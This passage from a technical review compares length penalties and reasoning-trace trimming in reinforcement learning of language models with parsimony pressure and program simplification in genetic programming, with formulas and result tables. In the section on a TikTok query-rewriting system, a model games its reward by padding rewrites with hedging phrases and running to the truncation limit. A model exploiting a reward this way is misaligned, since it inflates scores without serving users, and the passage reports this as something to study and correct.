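| Parameters | Starting model | DOT, 4K limit | DOT, 8K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens |
| 7 billion | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 tokens | 62.6%, 4,903 tokens |
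| 32 billion | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 tokens | 73.2%, 4,151 tokens |

With the 4K limit, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1% while its token use fell to 21.6% of the original. But DOT wasn't the only cause, because the model was also learning to solve more problems under a short limit. When Wu and colleagues removed DOT from the 8K recipe for that model, it still reached 51.5% accuracy with 6,879 tokens, so the rest of the training accounted for about five sixths of the fall in length and nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

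DOT itself still shortened responses by another 25% on the AIME and 35% on a set of easier competition problems, and accuracy changed by less than a point on each. It truncated fewer than 0.5% of the responses during training. Truncating so few could hardly have shortened responses so widely unless training on a few questions changed how the model answered others, as Wu and colleagues' explanation of the original growth requires.

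The overall limit mattered more than DOT for accuracy on hard problems. At every model size, the 4K limit lowered AIME accuracy by about eight or nine points compared with 8K. The same change lowered the smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 by less than one point. So the extra 1,500 to 2,000 tokens that the 8K models used on the AIME were probably not bloat, though a similar limit would do little harm on easier problems.

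Even with these rare cuts, entropy fell rapidly. Wu and colleagues found that the model's choices became closer to certain at words such as "wait", which had allowed it to branch into alternative approaches. To slow the fall in entropy, they added a KL penalty on the few tokens whose probabilities were most likely to change sharply. Without the penalty, the smallest model's accuracy under the 8K limit dropped to 47.9%, and its responses were longer.

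DOT also depends on cutting only a narrow set of responses. Training collapsed when the researchers moved the cutoff to one or two standard deviations above the mean. When they applied the cut to all groups, including those with wrong answers, accuracy dropped to 47.8% and responses were only 80 tokens shorter.

### When the excess costs nothing

A limit discourages length only if exceeding it reduces the reward. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at TikTok in which exceeding the limit didn't reduce the reward. A 7-billion-parameter language model rewrites a user's search query to account for the video they have just watched. The rewrite has a limit of 30 tokens. The reward comes from another model, which scores how relevant the rewrite is to videos that users went on to watch and to videos they ignored.

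The relevance model scored the first 30 tokens as though they were a complete query. A truncated query can still match videos, so it kept most of its reward, whereas a proof cut off halfway has no answer. The equivalent in genetic programming would be to prune an oversized program to fit the limit and give it the pruned version's fitness.

During a pilot, the average rewrite grew longer each week, and the share that hit the length limit rose sharply. Reward-based measures kept improving, so they didn't show the problem. The team noticed it because they also monitored length and the share of truncated rewrites.

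Truncation explains why running past the limit didn't lower the reward, but not why the model wrote more. Wen and colleagues found that, below the limit, rewrites grew because the model had learned to hedge by adding phrases for several things the user might mean. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared words with a video, and the videos people watched tended to cover more of those possible meanings. Hedging therefore raised the reward, and longer rewrites had room for more hedging.

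They multiplied the reward by two factors, one for each problem:

new reward = old reward × min(25 / L, 1)^0.05 × (0.98 if truncated, otherwise 1)

L is the rewrite's length in tokens. A truncated rewrite of 30 tokens loses less than 3% of its reward. The team tested the change by training two versions on the same week of data, one with the new factors and one without. The factors reduced the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of truncated rewrites from 82% to 38%.

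The main reward rose by 1.3%, but it includes the new factors, so shorter rewrites could have raised it without being any better. The relevance score for the videos people had watched is better evidence because it excludes those factors. It rose by 5%, so the shorter rewrites matched those videos better, at least according to the relevance model.

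## Do length penalties work as parsimony pressure does?

One of the two factors that Wen and colleagues used at TikTok slightly reduces the reward for every token beyond the 25th, so it puts a gradual penalty on length as well as a limit. Genetic programmers have penalized program size in a similar way since the early 1990s, and call this parsimony pressure. The known problems with parsimony pressure help explain why so many length penalties for language models have gone wrong, and why their designs have become so elaborate.

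### The price of a node

Poli and colleagues write the adjusted fitness of a program x as

f(x) − c × ℓ(x)

where f(x) is the original fitness, ℓ(x) is the program's size and c is a constant called the parsimony coefficient. Suppose a 20-node program passes 8 of 10 tests and a one-node program passes 2. With c at 0.01, they score 7.8 and 1.99. With c at 0.5, they score −2 and 1.5, so the useless program wins. The order flips when c passes about 0.32.

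If c is too small, programs still bloat wildly. If it is too large, fitness has almost no effect on the search, which converges on tiny programs that don't work. A good value depends on the problem, the operations available to the programs and other settings, so users have to tune c for each task. Even then, a constant c only partly controls how average size changes during a run.

Parsimony pressure often lowers average performance. Soule and Foster (1998) traced this to "failed" populations, whose poor results outweighed those of populations that used the pressure successfully. They also found that the relationship between size and performance within a population partly indicates whether that population is succeeding or failing. Wang and colleagues track nearly the same relationship when they measure the correlation between length and correctness within groups of rollouts.

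Poli's 2003 Tarpeian method randomly chooses some longer-than-average programs and sets their fitness to 0, so they can't become parents. Users adjust the pressure by changing how often the method chooses such programs. The method also saves time because the system never has to run the chosen programs.

On average, this method multiplies fitness instead of subtracting from it. If it picks 30% of the longer programs, each longer program keeps 70% of its fitness in expectation, and a good large program still outscores a useless small one. On rollouts, the method would save less computation, because a model has to write most of a response before anyone can tell that it is long. It would also mark some right answers as wrong.

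### Holding the average steady

Covariant parsimony pressure recalculates the coefficient in every generation:

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

The coefficient c is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from program size ℓ. Subtracting c × ℓ from fitness removes its covariance with size, so if programs are selected as parents in proportion to this adjusted fitness, average size should stay the same. In Poli and colleagues' runs of 500 generations on the six-input multiplexer, average size stayed the same apart from a small drift. In another version, the user sets a target for average size. Populations followed targets that stayed at 150 nodes, rose by one node per generation, or traced a sine wave.

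If a language model produces four rollouts of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and only the two longest are correct, the covariance of length and reward is 50 and the variance of length is 12,500. The rule then gives c = 50/12,500 = 0.004.

| Rollout | Reward | Adjusted reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0 | −0.4 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 0 | −0.8 | −1.34 |
| Right, 300 tokens | 1 | −0.2 | +1.34 |
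| Right, 400 tokens | 1 | −0.6 | −0.45 |

In the covariance model of training, average length now stays at 250 tokens. But training would encourage the wrong 100-token answer and discourage the right 400-token one.

If the two shortest rollouts had been the correct ones, c would be −0.004 and the rule would reward extra tokens. A wrong 400-token answer would then score 1.6 and a correct 100-token answer only 1.4. In this situation, which Wang and colleagues call overthinking, plain GRPO would tend to shorten responses on its own.

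Mistakes of this kind usually matter less in genetic programming, where fitness is often the sum of results from many tests and a smaller program may rank above one that is only slightly better. A verifiable reward usually has just two values, so a change in ranking can put a wrong answer above a right one. Many length penalties for language models therefore treat right and wrong answers differently.

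### Charging every response

The direct counterpart of parsimony pressure subtracts λ × length from the reward of every response. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test of this penalty with λ = 0.005, using GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. After 50 steps, the model's average response on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, had shrunk from an already short 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

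This change improved the adjusted reward. The model's average on GSM8K would have been 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 at the start and 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 after 50 steps. Using 49 fewer tokens added 0.245, while losing right answers subtracted only 0.183. This is the same failure as the tiny useless programs. By this arithmetic, λ would have had to be below about 0.0037 for the change to lower the adjusted reward.

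Lowering λ may not be enough, however. Li and colleagues tried several values, and with all of them responses shortened rapidly and task performance declined. They point out that the length term affects the advantage even when the responses in a group barely differ in correctness.

In the extreme case, every response in a group is wrong. The rewards then differ only through λ × length, and their standard deviation is λ times the standard deviation of length. When GRPO divides one by the other, λ cancels:

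A_i = (mean length − length of response i) / (standard deviation of length)

When every response to a problem is wrong, the rewards differ only by the length penalty, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's coefficient. A penalty of a millionth of a point per token then has the same effect as one of 0.005. On problems the model can't solve, training therefore teaches it to stop sooner. The same cancellation happens when every response is right. Dr. GRPO would avoid it, because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Tournament selection has a similar property to GRPO's, since if two programs tie on fitness, the smaller one wins however small the penalty coefficient c is.

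The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) raises a different objection, based on a model that infers what a user wants and writes a search query. The model's reasoning may be short because the request is obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Long reasoning may be redundant, or it may contain an inference that the query needs. A fixed length penalty doesn't distinguish between these cases. In training, the penalty briefly produced a mode with little visible reasoning, but under continued pressure the reasoning disappeared faster than the model could learn to keep its queries grounded without it.

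### Penalising only right answers

If the penalty applies only to right answers, a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. Nohara and colleagues give the formula for one such method, by Arora and Zanette:

reward = correct × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model, and the mean and standard deviation come from the right answers to the same problem. If α is below 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. In the example with four rollouts and α at 0.2, the right answers would score 0.95 and 0.85.

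The reward for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

s = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A right answer gets λ × s added to its reward. A wrong answer gets it only when s is negative, so it can be penalized for being long but not rewarded for being short. With λ at 1, the four rollouts would score 0, 0, 0.83 and 0.5. If all four were wrong, though, their rewards would differ only by the penalties on the longer ones, and GRPO would scale up those differences as before.

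Li and colleagues tried this reward, but training collapsed and they left it out of their results. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same reward lowered accuracy without causing a complete collapse. Leaving out failed runs creates the opposite problem to the one Soule and Foster described, because the omitted runs can't lower the reported averages.

Penalizing length only in right answers also makes the pressure uneven. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) examines a reward of 1 − γ × length for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. It finds that this reward dilutes the baseline for length and that the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty.

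A version of the earlier example shows how this can happen. With γ at 0.0005 and only the two longest responses right, the 400-token answer, the longest in the group, has an advantage of +0.94. If all four responses are right, its advantage is −1.34, and reducing γ doesn't help because γ cancels out. Training then pushes this right answer down harder than the wrong answers in the mixed group, whose advantage was −1.00.

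This may explain an odd result in Li and colleagues' tests of Arora and Zanette's penalty. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, after 800 steps of training with the penalty, was about as accurate on the 2024 AIME as it was with plain GRPO. On the much easier MATH-500, it scored 87.2% with plain GRPO, but 76.0% with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and 60.5% with a coefficient of 0.2. The penalty reduced accuracy only on MATH-500, where groups of right answers should be common, and the smaller coefficient prevented only part of the loss.

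The collapse doesn't always happen. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same penalty to the same starting model, which then scored 81.6% on competition problems from the MATH collection, about the same as with plain GRPO. The difference may come from the length of training or from how each implementation calculates advantages.

Some methods adjust the penalty to the difficulty of the problem. ALP, which Nohara and colleagues tested, uses

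reward = correct − β × length × max(share of right answers, 1/G)

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. If 15 of 16 rollouts are right, each token costs 15 times as much as when only one is right. *APR* (2026) describes two alternatives: A-DLP sets the coefficient from the gap between the model's accuracy and that of a reference model, and ShorterBetter uses the shortest right answer in each group as the target length. Adapting the coefficient is an old idea. Zhang and Mühlenbein showed in 1995 that adjusting c in each generation had some benefits in genetic programming.

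Nohara and colleagues' matched runs are the fairest comparison of these designs. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they tested a range of strengths for Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP and DRPO, which gives shorter correct answers more weight but never penalizes a correct one. All three methods produced similar hump-shaped curves of accuracy against length. Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce the shortening reported for a fourth method, GFPO. Among the first three, the strength seems to matter more than the formula, and the best strength varied between methods and models, much as good values of c vary between problems.

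### Targets and budgets

L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, trains a model to follow a length instruction. In the L1-Exact version, the reward falls as the response's length gets further from the target in either direction. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2* report warns that a model can meet an exact target by padding its response with repetition.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues' results fit this warning. They compared several methods on DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On MATH, L1-Exact used 3,734 tokens per response, more than the starting model, and was less accurate. On AIME, it used 4,138 tokens, about half as many as the starting model, and its accuracy fell by 17 points. The fixed target made the model write nearly the same amount on both benchmarks, although AIME is much harder.

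Their own method, Laconic, sets a budget B for the average response, so hard problems can use more than their share. The reward is

correct − λ × max((length − B) / B, 0)

and after each batch the system updates the penalty:

λ ← λ + η × (average length / B − 1)

Here η sets how fast λ changes, and λ stays between 0 and a ceiling. It rises when responses exceed the budget on average and falls when they stay within it, until it reaches 0 and training is plain GRPO again. Poli and colleagues had tried something similar with the covariant method, letting average program size change freely until it reached 250 nodes and then holding it there.

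Responses within the budget are not penalized. An earlier version penalized every token and drove the policy towards extremely short responses. λ is capped at B / (L_max − B), where L_max is the longest response allowed, and this cap fixes the flaw in the covariant example. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a limit of 4,000, λ can't exceed 1. A right answer of 3,000 tokens then scores at least 0.5, and one at the limit scores at least 0, the most a short wrong answer can score.

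Liu, Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, penalising only the excess length lowers accuracy by at most B / L_max. With these settings the bound is 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be very useful, so the experiments are better evidence. The averages below also cover two other mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training of DeepScaleR | 2024 AIME | MATH | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
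|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 85.9% | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Plain GRPO | 29.6% | 85.3% | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| L1-Exact | 22.0% | 82.6% | 44.6% | 3,904 |
| L1-Max | 25.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| Arora and Zanette | 32.7% | 82.0% | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 35.0% | 84.2% | 49.3% | 2,819 |
| Laconic | 34.8% | 85.6% | 50.3% | 2,462 |

The paper gives ThinkPrune's average as 49.7%, but its four scores average 49.3%. Laconic used 29% fewer tokens than plain GRPO and scored almost two points higher. On the AIME, it still scored four points lower than the starting model. Plain GRPO, which has no length penalty, scored nine points lower, which suggests that the short training limit caused much of the loss.

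On the distilled DeepSeek model, Laconic matched plain GRPO's accuracy with 40% fewer tokens, though both finished about two points below the starting model.

### Rescaling the reward

Li and colleagues' method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), divides the reward by 1 + α × (length / average length), as it did with learned rewards. With α at 0.33, the right answers in the four-rollout example score 0.72 and 0.65. As in the Tarpeian method, a long response loses a share of its reward, so a wrong answer still scores 0 at any length.

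The penalty also grows as the model succeeds more often, so it is weak early in training and stronger later without needing a schedule. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, responses lengthened at first, then shortened once performance had stabilised.

They choose α during a short trial at the start of training, looking for the largest value at which a top-scoring response of average length would almost never get a negative advantage. No value can achieve this when every response in a group is correct and their lengths differ. The rescaling curve is convex, so the group's average reward always exceeds that of an average-length response, which gives that response a negative advantage. They therefore drop those groups.

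These are the results for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The last row comes from separate training on programming problems.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Plain GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.7%, 11,496 tokens | 42.4%, 10,956 tokens | 41.6%, 7,504 tokens |

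On MATH-500, plain GRPO made responses 25% longer with no gain in accuracy. GR3 cut them to about a third of that length and raised accuracy by two points. GR3 drops groups in which every answer is right, so much of the shortening on easy problems probably came from training on harder ones. That would be the reverse of the spillover that Wu and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues also list models that other groups trained to be brief. DLER's released model, for instance, scored 49.5% on the AIME with 3,272 tokens. GR3 scored ten points higher but used over twice as many tokens. The models differ in their training data and length limits, so these figures don't show which penalty is better.

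### Rewarding the shortest right answer

Implicit Compression Regularization (ICR) leaves the reward alone. Before any clipping, it adds a constant α to the advantage of the shortest right answer in each group:

A_i + α, if response i is the shortest right answer; A_i otherwise

Correct answers never lose credit for being long, and the extra term disappears if every response is wrong. Wang and colleagues compared ICR with several penalties, using the same training data and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The results below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model.

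| Further training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4%, 8,809 tokens | 55.6%, 7,624 tokens |
| Plain GRPO | 69.5%, 5,689 tokens | 60.6%, 7,384 tokens |
| ICR | 71.3%, 4,716 tokens | 61.7%, 6,448 tokens |
| Kimi k1.5's reward | 60.3%, 2,993 tokens | 60.6%, 5,792 tokens |
| ShorterBetter | 60.9%, 3,302 tokens | 61.1%, 5,144 tokens |
| Penalty above 4,096 tokens | 66.3%, 4,712 tokens | 61.6%, 5,585 tokens |
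| ICR with that penalty | 67.5%, 4,101 tokens | 62.6%, 5,058 tokens |

On Qwen3-4B, ICR and the penalty above 4,096 tokens produced nearly identical average lengths, but ICR was five points more accurate. On the DeepSeek model, the choice of method hardly mattered. Kimi k1.5's reward lowered accuracy by nine points compared with plain GRPO on Qwen3-4B but did not lower it on the DeepSeek model, so a comparison on only one starting model could make this reward look either harmful or harmless.

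ICR depends on choosing only correct answers. When Wang and colleagues also allowed wrong answers, Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 5,888 tokens, slightly more than with plain GRPO. When they kept ICR's extra term but removed the GRPO objective, responses stayed short, at 4,815 tokens, but accuracy dropped to 68.4%.

They also tried two penalties at three strengths each. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length. The correlation between length and correctness also weakened, so there was less length left to cut without losing accuracy.

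The best time to apply a length penalty may depend on the model. If a model already writes too much, length is safest to cut early in training, while its shorter answers are still more often right. A base model that is still learning to reason may need to write longer answers first. Tang and colleagues encouraged long reasoning early in training and restrained it later.

### Collapse without a penalty

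A model's responses can become very short even when the reward has no length term. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. With plain GRPO and a reward for correctness and format, its responses stayed about the same length briefly, then shrank to almost nothing over 400 steps.

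They then added a second reward. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a list of criteria for good reasoning on each question and judged whether each response met them. Without a length penalty, responses now grew without limit and training became increasingly unstable. With all three terms, length stayed within a narrow band. The penalty was

0.15 × (1 − length / 256)

so 100 extra tokens cost about 0.06. The criteria together were worth 0.5, which means that 100 more tokens paid for themselves only if they met about 12% of the criteria by weight. In one example from the paper, the individual criteria carried weights of 15% to 35%.

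This is an ordinary additive penalty applied to right and wrong answers alike, the kind that Li and colleagues found always did harm. It may have worked here because the criteria kept the rewards in a group from tying. The system discarded any criterion that every response met or every response failed, so even when all the answers were right, reasoning quality could still outweigh length.

Yu, Feng and colleagues say the plain GRPO model learned a shortcut, giving terse answers without the reasoning. But most of the lost text may have contributed little to accuracy on these questions. On a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO scored only about one to two points below the full method on each of three benchmarks. The small gap supports this only if that model's responses also became much shorter.

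The result also limits Tang and colleagues' claim that response length grows continuously without explicit control. Length did grow in their mathematical training, but it collapsed in the audio experiment, which also had no explicit control. Short answers may have been right more often on the audio questions, in which case the covariance model would predict shrinkage, but the paper doesn't report the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

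### Effort settings

A length penalty applied in training fixes one trade-off between output length and performance for every user and purpose. An effort setting, such as the low, medium and high modes of Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model, leaves part of that choice to the user.

On the 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament, moving from the low-effort mode to medium raised accuracy by about 3.8 percentage points per 1,000 extra tokens, while moving from medium to high raised it by about 0.3. Medium is therefore the best choice for someone willing to use up to 1,000 extra tokens for each additional point. On the AIME, moving from medium to high added only about 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens, so the high setting is harder to justify there.

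A reward that matched this user's preference would set λ to 0.00001 per token. The penalty that ruined Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy was 500 times larger, at 0.005 per token. That was already too large for responses of under 100 tokens, and it would have subtracted 100 points from the reward for a 20,000-token response, when a right answer earns only one point.

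## Can the excess be removed afterwards?

A length penalty acts while the search is still running, so it can push the search towards short answers that don't work. Developers can instead let the search finish and then trim what it produced. Genetic programmers call this simplification, and for some kinds of useless code they can prove that the trimmed program will always give the same output. Developers of language models have no such proof for reasoning traces. Trimming a finished trace also saves no computation, because the model has already written it. To benefit, developers have to train a model on the shorter traces and check whether it still gets the right answers.

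### Rules that hold for every input

In *Numerical Simplification for Bloat Control and Analysis of Building Blocks*, Kinzett, Johnston and Zhang describe a simplifier that works upwards from the leaves of a program, checking each node against a list of algebraic rules. Two of those rules are enough to reduce the earlier nine-node program.

| Rule | Program | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x × x + 0 × (y − 3) | 9 |
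| 0 × A becomes 0 | x × x + 0 | 5 |
| A + 0 becomes A | x × x | 3 |

A stands for a branch of any size. Another rule on the list turns A ÷ A into 1, which is wrong when A is zero unless the system defines zero divided by zero as 1. A list of rules also misses any simplification it doesn't cover. This one, for example, can't shorten x + x + x to 3 × x.

Simplification is easier in linear genetic programming, where a program is a sequence of instructions that store their results in registers. Suppose the following program returns the value of r0.

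```
1   r1 = x × x
2   r2 = y − 3
3   r0 = r1 + 1
4   r2 = r2 × r0
```

A simplifier can read the program backwards, keeping only the instructions that r0 depends on. Line 4 changes r2, which doesn't affect the result, so the simplifier deletes that line. Line 3 sets r0 using r1, so the simplifier keeps lines 3 and 1 and deletes line 2. The remaining program returns x² + 1 for every input. This method uses no algebra, so it would miss a multiplication by zero that feeds into r0. Banzhaf and Bakurov point out that bloat in tree programs is mostly code of this kind, which is connected to the output but has no effect on it.

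Javed, Gobet and Lane (2022), in *Simplification of genetic programs*, call a simplification method exact if it preserves the program's meaning and approximate if it may change that meaning. They compare simplification to compiler optimization, except that a compiler has to preserve the meaning, while simplifiers usually alter it somewhat.

### Deleting code on trial

A simplifier can also delete a random part of the program, run the rest on the tests, and restore the part if any result changes. This needs no rules, but it guarantees the same behaviour only on the tests. Suppose the tests use x = 1, 2 and 3, and a program returns x × x when x is positive and 7 otherwise. Trial deletion can reduce it to x × x, because no test uses zero or a negative number. The deletion repairs the program if the task was to square numbers, but breaks it if 7 was the right answer for those untested inputs.

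On at least one set of problems, simplification repaired evolved programs much more often than it broke them. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) took programs that had passed every training test on 24 introductory programming problems. The programs were written in Push, a language in which any sequence of instructions runs, so a deletion can't cause a syntax error. Each program went through 10,000 simplification attempts, about as much work as ten generations with a population of 1,000. Most programs shrank to half their size or less.

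Simplifying a program that failed on new inputs produced one that worked on them 34% of the time, while simplifying a program that already worked broke it only 1.3% of the time. Overall, the share of programs that worked on new inputs rose from 65% to 76%. Most of the repaired programs were small, with fewer than about 25 elements after simplification. An exact method could not have produced this gain, because it never changes a program's output.

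*Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports a smaller benefit on 18 benchmarks. The final, simplified programs worked on all new inputs 84.3% of the time, compared with an average of 79.9% for all successful programs found in the same runs. Trimming may not help bloated programs as much, since Helmuth and colleagues note that programs in their system don't generally grow over time.

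### Simplifying during the run

Simplifying programs every few generations can keep them small while the search continues. Kinzett and colleagues did this every fourth generation, with a population of 1,000. When the task was to recognise coins in noisy images, programs ended up with about 40% fewer nodes. Programs still grew, but more slowly, when crossover produced 85% of the children, and their size levelled off when crossover produced 15% and mutation produced most of the rest.

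Removing useless code is risky because it can become useful later. If the target in the earlier example were x² + y − 3, the nine-node program would need only one mutation to reach it, changing the 0 to a 1. The simplified program, x × x, would have to gain four nodes. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) raises this concern about losing neutral variation, meaning differences between programs that don't affect fitness. Kinzett and colleagues found that simplification destroyed some of the small branches that programs share, but that new and more diverse ones appeared, which they think made up for the loss. Helmuth and colleagues say that earlier attempts to control growth in Push by simplifying programs during a run had mixed success.

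Banzhaf and Bakurov simplified copies of the evolving trees, so the simplification did not affect evolution. Replacing branches with smaller ones that had the same outputs made the copies two to three times smaller. Allowing replacements with approximately the same outputs made them 10 to 20 times smaller, but the simplified versions of the best programs then barely improved as the run progressed, and some consisted of a single node.

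### Choosing the shortest trace

The simplest way to get a shorter reasoning trace is to sample several and keep the shortest correct one. Zhai and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. When the model had produced two correct traces, keeping the shorter one reduced the length by 11.8% on average. With three, the reduction was 16.3%.

That is a small saving for a model whose correct traces were 69% redundant by their forced-answer test. All the traces come from the same policy, so they tend to share the same redundancy, and choosing among them only exploits chance differences in length. Both figures are consistent with trace lengths that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 20% of the mean. If that held for larger samples, choosing the shortest of 16 correct traces would save only about 35%.

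Sampling three traces also costs about three times as much as sampling one, so the method is only useful for building training data.

Stopping the model early would save computation, but it requires a rule for when to stop. Zhai and colleagues tested one on 450 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, stopping once two consecutive steps ended by mentioning the same number. This cut the average trace by 68%, from 1,369 words to 432, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The rule can fail because DeepSeek-R1 often restates an intermediate result before using it. When calculating 12 × 15 − 30, for example, a model might end two consecutive steps with 180. The rule would stop there and return 180 instead of 150.

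The rule removed almost the same share of the text that the forced-answer test had found redundant, but it often cut in the wrong place. The test located each cut by comparing answers with the known solution, which isn't available when a model is solving a new problem. So a trace can be 69% redundant with no easy way to remove the excess.

### Dropping the less important words

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model on shortened versions of its own traces, leaving out any that reach a wrong answer. A small language model, trained on GPT-4's judgements of which words matter, scores every token. Numbers and equations tend to score higher than connecting words such as "so" and "since". TokenSkip then keeps a chosen share of the highest-scoring tokens, between 50% and 100% of the trace. The training prompt includes this share, so users can set it later. The table gives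 results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of tokens to keep | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2%, 213 tokens | 48.6%, 503 tokens |
| 0.9 | 86.1%, 198 tokens | 47.8%, 448 tokens |
| 0.7 | 82.5%, 150 tokens | 46.7%, 349 tokens |
| 0.5 | 78.2%, 113 tokens | 40.2%, 292 tokens |

Retraining matters a great deal. When Xia and colleagues cut off the original model's outputs at around 104 tokens on GSM8K, without retraining the model, its accuracy was 7%. Larger models seem to tolerate compression better. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's outputs on GSM8K shrank from 313 tokens to 181, and it lost less than 0.4% in accuracy.

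The savings on MATH-500 are less certain. Many responses there ran into the length limit, so the researchers lowered the limit in proportion to the share of tokens to keep. At a ratio of 0.5, the limit was 512 tokens instead of 1,024, which by itself would reduce the average length. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) reports that most responses from models trained with TokenSkip reached the maximum length, and suggests that the method removes words the model needs in order to finish. That paper also gives a prompt for compressing traces with a DeepSeek model, which is told to delete unimportant words without changing, reordering or adding any, so that it could still reconstruct the original.

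Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, tested TokenSkip again alongside their own method, MIST, which estimates each token's importance from the model's internal states instead of using a separate scorer. MIST combines an estimate of how much less likely the right answer becomes when the token's internal state is removed from the full trace with an estimate of how much more likely it becomes when the model has only that state and no trace. On 100 traces from a small model, the exact versions of these two measures ranked tokens almost independently (correlation −0.07), so a token's importance depends heavily on how it is defined.

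The figures below are averages over five settings that keep between 50% and 90% of the tokens.

| Model and benchmark | TokenSkip: accuracy change | TokenSkip: tokens saved | MIST: accuracy change | MIST: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | −4.3 | 20.0% | −2.4 | 21.3% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −2.1 | 10.4% | −1.3 | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | −4.1 | 10.2% | +5.3 | 9.3% |
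| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | −2.3 | 13.8% | +1.2 | 10.6% |

MIST did better on accuracy in all four cases. Both methods deleted an average of 30% of the training tokens, but the models' outputs shrank by only 9% to 21%. Xia and colleagues' own TokenSkip results for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 show an average reduction of 28%, twice what the new test found. The lower length limit probably explains part of that gap.

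All of these models normally generate a few hundred tokens per problem, so the results may not apply to reasoning models that generate thousands.

### Trimming before self-distillation

Tang and colleagues used trimming on a much larger scale, as a stage in training their trillion-parameter model. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the model's traces were long and repetitive. They sampled several answers to each question, kept the shortest correct one, and asked the model to remove any parts it judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the trimmed traces for three epochs. This is called self-distillation, because the model learns from its own outputs.

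| Benchmark | After first reinforcement learning | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 AIME | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| February 2026 HMMT | 66.2% | 71.2% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 59.3% | 63.8% |

Accuracy rose on all seven mathematics benchmarks, so the trimming can't have done much harm. It may not have caused the gains, though, because the same stage also filtered out wrong answers and removed numerical errors that had built up between the training and sampling software.

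Starting again from the base model, which had no tendency to write at length, is a sensible precaution. The first round of training had given the policy this tendency, and fine-tuning that policy on shorter text might have suppressed it only partly.

### Why trimming a trace needs statistics

Replacing 0 × A with 0 is safe because multiplication works the same way in every program. No comparable rule exists for reasoning traces. Whether a sentence such as "let me check that again" affects the answer depends on the model's weights and the rest of the trace, so deleting it may change the answer in one trace but not in another. Fine-tuning adds another uncertainty because it changes the weights used for every question, including those not in the training data.

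Developers therefore have to compare accuracy before and after removing the excess, and small losses are hard to detect. On 500 problems with accuracy near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about three percentage points if their mistakes are independent. TokenSkip lost 1.9 points on MATH-500 when keeping 70% of the tokens. That difference could be chance, but the true loss could also be six or seven points. Testing both models on the same problems reduces the noise somewhat. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many problems.

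Trial deletion in genetic programming relies on tests too, but a program normally gives the same output for the same input, so a single failed test is enough to reject a deletion. But a language model that gives a wrong answer after compression might have given the same wrong answer before compression.

An average can also hide losses on hard problems. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, redundancy fell as problems got harder for all four models. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, it was 73% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 46% on the hardest. Cutting the last 60% of every trace would remove mostly waste on the easy problems, but on the hard ones it would usually remove steps the model needed.

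Building the training set from correct traces makes this worse. If a model solves 95% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, only 17% of the correct traces come from hard problems, so the model practices brevity mostly on problems that are easy to answer briefly.

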